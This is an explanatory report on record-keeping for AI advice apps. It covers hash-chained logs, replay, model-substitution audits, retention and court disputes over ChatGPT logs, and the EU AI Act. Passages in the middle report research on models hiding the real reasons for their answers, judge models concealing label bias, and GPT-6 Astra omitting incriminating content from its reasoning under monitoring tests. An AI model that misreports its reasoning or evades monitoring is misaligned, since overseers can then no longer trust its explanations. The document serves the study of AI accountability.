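| User's message (60 words) | 0.4 KB |
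| Draft (200 words) | 1.2 KB |
| Judge's scores, reasons and feedback (150 words) | 0.9 KB |
| Revision (200 words, needed for a third of answers) | 0.4 KB |
| Retrieved passages (900 words) | 5.4 KB |
| Versions, settings, times and links | 2.0 KB |
| Total | 10.3 KB |

A million such entries a day take up about 10 gigabytes, or a little under 4 terabytes over a year, which fits on one large hard drive. With two backup copies, the total is about 11 terabytes. The estimate assumes that the service stores each message once and refers to its system prompt and criteria by version number. If it copied a 2,000-word prompt and 3,000 words of criteria into every entry, the log would be about four times as large. Images and audio would add much more, because one two-megabyte photo takes up as much space as about 200 entries.

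Searching the log is likely to be harder than storing it. If the judge sent back a third of the drafts, as in PAIR-SAFE, the service would produce more than 300,000 revisions a day, too many for anyone to read. An auditor would need to search for every revision in which the judge counted a warning as confrontation and the draft mentioned medication. That works only if the log stores the verdict, the measure and the version of the criteria in separate fields rather than in one block of text.

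Companies often save money on monitoring by keeping a random sample of records. A 1% sample is enough to estimate how often the judge removes medical warnings, but it would have a 99% chance of omitting the answer that a particular user complains about. Under OpenTelemetry's format, when a deployer stores the text separately, the software should pass on the text of every call, even those that the monitoring sample leaves out.

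## What can a log prove, and what can it not?

The company that runs an advice app usually keeps its log. If the user in the antidepressant case complains, the company has a motive to change the judge model's verdict from REVISE to ALLOW. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, but only under certain conditions. Even an unaltered log may not show why the system gave a particular answer.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

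In a hash chain, each entry's hash (its short code) depends on both the entry itself and the code before it. Real systems use a standard function such as SHA-256:

new code = SHA-256(previous code followed by new entry)

The toy version below uses simpler arithmetic. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number of letters in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, 10.

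| Entry | Calculation | Stored code | Code if REVISE becomes ALLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft written | 7 × 10 + 12 = 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 2. Verdict REVISE | 7 × 82 + 13 = 587 | 87 | 7 × 82 + 12 = 586, so 86 |
| 3. Revision sent | 7 × 87 + 12 = 621 | 21 | 7 × 86 + 12 = 614, so 14 |

If someone changes only the word REVISE, the second entry no longer matches its stored code, 87. If they also replace 87 with 86, the third entry should have the code 14, but the log still has 21. To hide one change, they would have to recompute every later code.

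The toy function is easy to cheat. "Verdict PASSED" has as many letters as "Verdict REVISE", so it gives the same code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

### What the log's keeper can still do

A deployer that controls the whole log can recompute it, writing 86 and 14 in place of 87 and 21, and the altered chain passes every check. It can also delete the third entry, because the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed DNA, acknowledges both weaknesses in the system's log. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor already knows the correct last code.

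An event can also be missing because it never entered the chain. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured how often this happens by accident in a system that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as issuing a refund. The system saves each decision to a hash chain before replying, and returns no decision if the save fails. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision the system returned was in the chain.

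Shaw then tried a common faster setting, in which the database confirms a write before the data is safely on disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the client had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

An advice app could adopt the stricter rule of sending no answer until it has saved the log entry. On a laptop, one customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second, and 99% of them took half a second or less. A service that gives a million answers a day averages about 12 a second, so the rule looks practical, although busy periods would need more capacity.

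The stricter rule can produce the opposite error, a record of something that never took effect. Shaw found 287 recorded decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline. Likewise, an entry for a delivered answer shows that the app tried to send it, not that the user read it. A chain also preserves false entries, so every code will still match if the app logs the wrong model version.

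### Signatures, outside timestamps and receipts

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check with the matching public key. If the deployer signs the whole log, it can change an entry and sign again. Signatures are more useful when each company signs its own part of the log, an option Ojewale and colleagues suggest. For example, if a separate vendor runs the judge model and signs every verdict, the deployer can't change REVISE to ALLOW without the vendor's key.

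Outside timestamps make it harder to recompute the chain. At regular intervals, the deployer sends its latest code to an independent service, which returns a signed note of the code and the time. The service receives only the code, so it learns nothing about the conversations.

The app in the antidepressant case sent its answer at 21:04. If the deployer gets a timestamp every hour on the hour, it can rewrite that entry unnoticed until 22:00. After that, a rewritten chain would no longer match the code in the 22:00 timestamp. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, points out that the interval between timestamps determines how much recent history could disappear without immediate detection. At a million answers a day, one hour covers about 42,000 answers.

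The service that protects the log has to be independent of the deployer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's CloudTrail protects cloud logs with hashes but requires customers to trust Amazon, an arrangement that fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. The same problem arises when a deployer answers a complaint with its own log.

None of this reveals an event that the deployer never logged, but a receipt could. With each answer, the app could give the user a signed code computed from the log entry. If the deployer later can't produce a matching entry, the receipt proves that something is missing. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already works this way. Shaw explains that the log's operator signs a promise to include each certificate, and auditors check that it was included.

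### Proving one entry among a million

An auditor checking a receipt against a simple chain would have to work through every entry up to the next timestamp, including other people's conversations. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software computes a hash of each entry. It combines the hashes of A and B, and those of C and D, then combines the two results into a single hash called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the deployer supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor computes the root from these and checks that it matches the root the deployer timestamped earlier.

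This proof needs two hashes besides the entry itself. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so proving one entry among 1,048,576 (2^20) takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they come to 640 bytes, compared with the roughly 10 gigabytes estimated earlier for a day's log. The auditor doesn't see anyone else's conversation.

The method also works for much larger logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Similar proofs can show that today's tree still contains yesterday's entries unchanged, but not that the deployer entered everything that happened.

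### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator who trusts the log may still want to rerun the request to see whether the system behaves the same way. It often won't, partly because models choose words at random from a weighted list. With the temperature of 0.7 in the antidepressant entry and no fixed seed (a number that makes the random choices repeatable), the wording of the draft would probably change on every run.

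Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. The underlying reason is rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. If a computer keeps only three significant figures, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010.

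Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model adds its numbers. Other traffic at that moment can therefore change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or type of processors can also alter the answer. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a tiny difference early on can change the whole line of reasoning.

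Engineers can fix this, but the fix slows the system down. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the research, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched once the calculations no longer depended on batch size, and Morph puts the slowdown for full repeatability at about 34%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a repeatable mode to SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

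A deployer that runs its own model can use a mode like this, but one that rents a model through an API depends on the provider. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sending thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's API. The answers rarely diverged, and when they did, it was mostly at a small number of positions in the text. Even a rare divergence could matter if it occurs where the model either begins a warning or leaves it out.

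The model may also be gone or changed under the same name by the time someone complains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than OpenAI tested at launch. A deployer that expects complaints months later would need the provider to keep old versions available.

Exact replay, where possible, can test whether a log entry was true when the app wrote it, which a hash can't do. If the logged model, instructions and seed reproduce the draft word for word, the entry was almost certainly true.

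### Did the named model write the answer?

A log's model field often contains only the name that the provider's API returned. A provider could save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. Researchers have developed tests to detect this.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers models whose weights are public, so an auditor can run a trusted copy. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and several from the copy, scores them all and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the same model wrote them all, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank. If it comes first or last too often, the provider is probably serving something else. The researchers also tested the method on a compressed version of the named model, which is harder to spot than a completely different model.

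*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for providers that substitute a cheaper model on only a fraction of requests. Honest providers also alter their output, for example through temperature settings and default system prompts, but these changes make all the answers somewhat more or less typical of the model. A substitute adds a few answers that the named model would be very unlikely to write. The test checks for those outliers, and it detected low rates of substitution with few queries.

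An auditor can use either test to check the service during the test period, but not to establish which model answered at 21:04 on 14 November. Both tests are also harder to apply to a closed model, because no outsider has a trusted copy. A signed statement of the exact model version with every response would help an investigator more, but the investigator would still have to trust the provider to state the version truthfully.

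### Are a model's stated reasons evidence?

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much less reliable than reading the reasoning it wrote before answering.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted sentences in the written reasoning of three open models. The models had to list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and they normally included Einstein more than 99% of the time. Each planted sentence was an instruction to leave out the expected name, with either an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one. The researchers ran 50 such questions 100 times for each model and condition, then asked the models why the name was missing.

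| Model | Name still listed, absurd reason | Planted reason admitted | Name still listed, plausible reason | Planted reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

The written reasoning clearly affected the answers. When the planted reason was absurd, the later explanations were mostly invented, such as a wish to include a wider range of fields. The admission rates are probably too low, because they seem to include answers that still listed the name, where the model had nothing to admit. Excluding them would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate from 5% to about 7% for absurd reasons, and from 35% to about 63% for plausible ones.

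The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also omit what shaped that answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models hints about a user's views, such as their politics. Among answers that followed the hint, they counted how often the reasoning mentioned the decision to follow it. All 15 models mentioned it less often when the hint came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

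Some advice apps look up saved notes or past chats. If a note that someone "dislikes being told what to do" leads the model to soften a medical warning, its reasoning may never mention the note. That is another reason to log the note.

Explanations still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its decision in a similar case. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted its verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the predictors made 11–37% fewer errors with the explanations. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a stronger model. However, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the similar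 case wrong.

OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they may have little bearing on ordinary advice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a full set of tests of whether written reasoning matches what the model did. A deployer therefore can't look up how far to trust the written reasoning of the model it has chosen.

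### The reasons a judge model gives

In the antidepressant entry, the judge's stated reason for sending back the draft is "Warns the client and tells them what to do". That reason fits the draft, but it may not be what determined the verdict.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models to choose between pairs of texts with false labels, such as a date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other. When the researchers swapped the dates on pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer shifted by 30 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the labels either. Qwen3-235B's choices on factual answers shifted by 32 points even though it cited the dates in 57% of its reasons. These are old models, and newer ones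 may behave better.

Judge models can also reach the same verdict as experts for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) studied whether judge models can detect when a medical chatbot's answer is incomplete, the fault in the antidepressant case. They did little better than chance. When a judge model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they cited the same main omission only 24.6% of the time and entirely different concerns 30.2% of the time. A deployer that checks only whether its judge model's verdicts match those of clinicians would miss these differences.

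An investigator can still test the reason a judge gives by changing the draft. If the judge cites a warning as its reason and its verdict stays the same after the warning is removed, the warning can't have been the deciding reason. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this kind of test on health conversations. For each of 493 criteria, they gave the judge one answer written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in 37.7% of pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 17% or 32% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. The judge was a small 2024 model and some of the test answers may have been faulty, so a current judge would probably do better.

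A deployer can make the reasons more informative by having the judge record its evidence before it scores. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, and then score from those notes alone, without editing them. This made both verdicts and reasons markedly less sensitive to misleading labels. The judge can still choose its quotations badly, but it can't choose them to justify a score it has already given.

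### Did the judge cause the omission?

The antidepressant log records three events in order: a draft with the warning, a verdict of REVISE, and a revision without the warning. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. The first model might drop the warning in any rewrite, whatever the feedback, for example to keep the answer short.

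The deployer can investigate by running the same conversation many times with and without the judge, using the same versions and settings. A third set of runs, in which the criteria no longer count medical warnings as confrontation, separates the effect of that rule from the effect of rewriting. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Runs | Delivered answers with the warning |
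|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 200 | 184 (92%) |
| With the judge | 200 | 118 (59%) |
| With the judge, after correcting the criteria | 200 | 180 (90%) |

The judge lowers the warning's survival rate by 33 percentage points (margin of error about ±8 points). Correcting the criteria reverses nearly all of this drop, so the main problem is the rule about confrontation rather than rewriting itself. The remaining gap between 92% and 90% could easily be chance.

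People, rather than a model, should count the warnings, because a comparison's result can depend on which model scores it. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), one judge model scored one of two systems higher by 0.10, while a stronger judge's scores showed no clear difference on the same responses. Two people could read 600 short answers in about a day. The deployer should also vary the user's wording, because a result for one message may not hold for someone who asks whether they can skip a few tablets.

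The comparison describes how the system tends to behave, but it can also help an investigator assess a single complaint when the deployer kept only the delivered answer. With the judge, 82 of the 200 answers lacked the warning, and about 16 would have lacked it anyway. Assuming that the judge never leads the model to add a missing warning, it accounts for about 66 of the 82 omissions, or four in five. The investigator could conclude that the judge probably removed the warning from this user's answer, with about a one in five chance that the draft never contained it.

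The full log removes that doubt because it includes the draft. The app sends a draft unchanged unless the judge objects, so if the entry is genuine, the user would have received the warning had the judge not objected. The saved draft is therefore better evidence about this answer than hundreds of replays.

It is still unclear why the judge objected this time, since most answers in the invented test kept their warning. A random choice of words may have changed the verdict, and we can't tell from the judge's stated reason whether it did. The log also can't show what the user would have done after reading the warning. They might have called the prescriber that evening or stayed off the tablets anyway, but only the user and the people who know them could provide evidence of that.

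## Who may read the records, and how long should they be kept?

The log entry that would prove what happened in the antidepressant case also records that a particular person stopped taking an antidepressant without asking their prescriber. Other entries in the same log may describe a debt, an affair or a plan to leave a violent partner. The deployer can't keep the evidence without keeping these disclosures, because an investigator needs the exact words to judge whether the answer was bad. Keeping the log longer and letting more people open it improves the chance of a fair investigation, but also increases the damage if the wrong person reads it.

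### Thirty days, six months or three years

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes how long the company usually keeps conversations. When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. For businesses that use its API, the 30 days start when the exchange takes place, and under a "zero data retention" agreement OpenAI never logs the text. A deployer that builds an advice app on the API may therefore hold the only lasting record.

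The table compares three periods for such an app, assuming that a user has one conversation with it each week.

| Retention period | What an investigator can examine | What a thief gets about one user | What a litigant can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Complaints that arrive within the month | About 4 conversations | Almost nothing, unless the company stops deleting in time |
| Six months | Harm that comes to light at a later appointment; the effect of a recent update | About 26 conversations | The disputed answer, if a lawyer acts within half a year |
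| Three years | Slow harm, such as a poor pension choice; rules the company has since withdrawn | About 156 conversations | Most of the relevant history, and a lot that is irrelevant |

Thirty days is too short a time to keep records of sensitive advice. Low mood can return weeks after someone stops an antidepressant, so the entry from 14 November could be deleted before the user connected the relapse with the app.

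Old logs are also the best evidence of how a system behaved before someone fixed it. In March 2026, a judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop its system from reproducing news articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A litigant who wants three years of conversations may not be the person the advice harmed. It could be a spouse in a custody case or a former employer. A company that says it cares about privacy may also be asked why it has so much data to lose. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, makes this point about OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* and argues that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it.

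A single retention period for all records is hard to defend. A deployer could keep the full text for six months and the versions, verdicts and approvals for several years. It could also suspend deletion of an entry when a user complains, a crisis check is triggered or someone reports a death. The six-month period is a judgement rather than a research finding, and suspending deletion does little to help users who never learn that the app removed a warning.

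Companies shouldn't decide alone how long to keep records, because deletion protects them as well as their users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman says in a California lawsuit that OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A company that deletes such flags after a month leaves less evidence of what it knew about a user.

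### The order to keep deleted chats

The most extensive public dispute over deleting chatbot records arose from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied the newspaper's articles to train its models. Other publishers brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of copying, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, often because users had asked it to.

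In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would. Judge Wang then ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Three days later, she declined to reconsider.

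OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), it argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and forced it to abandon its promise to let users decide what it kept. Stein rejected the objection. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

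*OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* reports that a few users tried to join the case to protect their chats, but the court turned them away because they weren't parties to it. The court's order exempted ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers and businesses with zero data retention, but not people using the free version, who had the least power to negotiate.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chat records as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites. So if someone in Ohio deleted a chat about suicidal thoughts in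 June 2025, OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT's replies, but not if the person lived in France. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access this data.

The two sides also disagreed about which chats OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the publishers at one point demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million, without users' names. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations and produce only those, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Stein upheld that ruling in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

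OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, the 20 million conversations involved in a case about newspaper articles would include at least 10,000 such messages.

The publishers describe what happened next in their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and therefore had to replace more than a million of the chosen conversations. They also accuse it of claiming that it couldn't readily search its logs while it held 78 million de-identified conversations.

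OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest disclosures of evidence in US litigation, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The copyright claims were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If the publishers are right about the deletions, the order kept many private chats against users' wishes and still failed to preserve the evidence.

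### What the technical compromises give up

Redaction can remove information an investigator needs. *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, from Particle.news, reports that the publishers complained that OpenAI's redactions hid the names of news outlets and journalists. An advice app that redacted the names of medicines would create the same problem, because nobody could check whether a warning was medically sound. Too little redaction is also a risk, because a user who mentions being the only midwife on an island can be identified without a name.

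A deployer can store conversations separately from their metadata (times, model versions, verdicts and rule numbers) and give fewer people access to the conversations. Staff could then count how often the judge objected to a warning without reading anyone's messages, although they would have to read some to check whether the objections were right. The metadata is sensitive too, because even an entry showing that the crisis protocol started at three in the morning reveals a lot about the user.

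Encryption makes the text unreadable without a key. If the deployer holds the key, encryption protects the text when a disk is stolen but not when someone steals an employee's login, and a court can order the deployer to decrypt it. If only the user holds the key, nobody else can read the entry without the user's help, so the deployer can't investigate its own errors alone. The evidence is also lost if the user loses the key or dies.

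An access log records who opened which entry and why, so staff who read entries out of curiosity risk being caught, though the log doesn't block them. It also misses any copy that leaves by another route. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reports that a Californian sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that tracking code on its website sent users' queries to Meta and Google.

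Analysts studying how people use a system may not need to read individual conversations. In Anthropic's Clio, a model summarises each conversation while leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group that is large enough, so analysts can read the descriptions instead of the chats. A deployer could use this method to discover that its app often softens advice about medication. But it couldn't use the descriptions to answer one user's complaint, and a rare fault might fall into a group too small to be described.

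Keeping hashes in place of text, as Ojewale and colleagues favour, doesn't hide a short message. A thief can hash a list of likely messages and look for a match, which takes at most two guesses if the message is a yes-or-no answer. With 200 medicines, 50 expressions of time and 1,000 variations in wording, a sentence of the form "I stopped taking my [medicine] [some time] ago" has 10 million possible versions. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in a hundredth of a second.

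Software can add a random number to each message before hashing it, but this helps little if the log stores the number beside the hash. The thief then has to repeat the search for each message, but at the same speed, a million messages take less than three hours. It would be better for the software to use a long random number, give it to the user and keep no copy. The thief would then have to guess the number as well, which isn't practical. A user who had saved both the message and the number could still prove what they wrote.

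The same method can make deletion compatible with the hash chains described earlier. If each link depends on an entry's hash rather than its text, the deployer can delete the text and the number without breaking the chain. After that, however, the deployer can no longer explain the answer if someone complains about it.

### Who should be able to read an entry?

People who ask about the antidepressant entry may need quite different parts of it.

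| Who asks | What they need | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The conversation, the draft and the verdict | Someone else may have their phone or password |
| The treating clinician | The advice and its date | The user may have told the chatbot things they wanted to keep from the clinician |
| Relatives after a death | Conversations that bear on the death | The user may have written about those relatives |
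| The deployer | The entry under complaint; metadata for the rest | Staff may browse, or the company may use the text for other purposes |
| The provider | What went into its model and what came out | Another company gets a copy |
| A regulator | Statistics, and full entries for a specific inquiry | It may collect far more than it needs |
| Researchers | Group summaries or a de-identified sample | They may recognise someone |
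| A court | Entries relevant to the claim | The user's opponent reads them |

The user has the strongest claim to read the records, because the private information is theirs and they know best whether the answer misled them. But the deployer should check who is asking before releasing old conversations, because a controlling partner can easily request them from the user's phone.

Clinicians should normally see an entry only if the user shares it or consents to its release. This would still help the many people who see a professional after asking AI, because they could show the professional the answer, and the professional might notice a missing warning at once.

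A provider rarely needs to know who the user is. If the deployer suspects that the model caused a problem, it can send the provider the draft and the instructions after removing personal details. A regulator usually needs to see patterns first, such as how often an app removed medical warnings, and only then a few full entries.

Public authorities may also want to use the records to investigate the user. The Florida attorney general said the office would subpoena OpenAI after a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, Bloomberg Law reports. So a deployer can't honestly promise users that its logs will be used only to support their complaints.

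### The Soelberg and Adams chats

Access after a death is harder, because the person who could consent has died. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then died by suicide. In December, the bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025).

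The estate alleges that ChatGPT deepened Soelberg's paranoia. In one exchange, ChatGPT suggested that Adams was either conspiring to keep a printer switched on or had been conditioned to do so without knowing it (Dataconomy, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself*, 2025). The estate also says OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history (Fortune, 2025). Without that history, the estate can't tell how typical such exchanges were, or how often ChatGPT urged Soelberg to get help.

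According to the complaint, OpenAI's reason was a separate confidentiality agreement. The company expressed sympathy in its public response to the suit. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had no clear policy for handling a user's data after death, according to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*.

The request raises a real privacy question, because the chats belonged to the son and his mother's estate asked for them. But OpenAI has used a dead user's chats in its own defence. Two weeks before the Adams suit, it answered a claim over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine by citing a "full reading of his chat history". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That may be accurate, and a defendant is entitled to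 present its evidence, but a bereaved family can't test such a claim unless it can read the same history.

Soelberg's own estate filed a second suit, in federal court, on 29 December 2025. It focuses on his suicide, while the state case focuses on the killing of his mother, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case or pause it until the state court finished. The judge refused on 13 April 2026, so the two cases are proceeding at the same time, according to Courthouse News. That ruling was about the overlap between the cases and didn't settle who may see the chats.

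Courts can act quickly when the need is urgent. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge in the stalking case ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers by 17 April, eight days after she sued. Most bereaved families have no such emergency and may not have a lawyer. An app could let users name someone who may read their conversations after they die. If they named nobody, an independent reviewer could read the conversations and release the parts relevant to the death. Either arrangement would work only if the company stopped deleting the user's conversations as soon as it learned of the death.

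### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

A legal privilege lets someone keep certain communications out of evidence, such as what they told their lawyer. The case for extending it to AI is that people now tell chatbots the same things, and may hold back or not ask if an opponent could read the conversation. The lack of a privilege also does more harm to people who can't afford professionals. If they ask a chatbot to explain a letter, they may have to disclose the exchange, which would have been confidential with a solicitor.

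In June 2026, Justice Rhonda Fischer of the Nassau County Supreme Court, a New York trial court, blocked a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), she ruled that the chats were legal research and work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. That reasoning wouldn't obviously protect a question about stopping an antidepressant, which has nothing to do with preparing a case.

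The main argument against a privilege for chatbot conversations is that professional privilege comes with duties. Lawyers and doctors must put the client or patient first and can lose their licence if they don't, a penalty that can't apply to a chatbot because it has no licence. It would also be hard to decide where the privilege began, since people raise health or legal worries in the middle of conversations about dinner or work.

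A privilege could also hide evidence of harm. If it had covered the alleged stalker's chats, he might have been able to keep them from the woman who said she was in danger. In the Adams case, the son's estate might have been able to withhold the chats from the mother's estate. Professional privileges often have exceptions for threats to other people, and an AI privilege would need them too.

If the company held the privilege, OpenAI or a deployer could use it to withhold records from people harmed by its advice. A user who held the privilege could keep their chats from a hostile spouse and still produce them in a claim against the company. The user in the antidepressant case would need both rights, and would also need the draft and the verdict, which only the deployer has.

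## What records and notices does the law require?

If the company behind the support app had deleted the rejected draft and the judge's verdict that same evening, it probably would not have broken any law. Most record-keeping rules cover the message that a customer or patient received, not earlier drafts. Most notice rules require only that users be told they are talking to a machine. Any further duties depend on where the company operates and how it describes its product.

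### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and those that help companies monitor it once it is in use.

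The article doesn't list what a log entry for an advice system should contain. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a camera against a database. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

A company could therefore argue that rejected drafts are working material and don't belong in the log. But a judge model that removes medical warnings is a risk, and an investigator would struggle to identify it without the drafts. Including them fits the article's purpose better, although no court can settle the matter until the duty applies. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is inadequate when people and AI work together,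 because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out.

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence over them. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

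Under the Act, a company that builds an AI system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider, even if it rents the model from another company. The support app's company would be a provider, so it couldn't leave the logging to its model supplier.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

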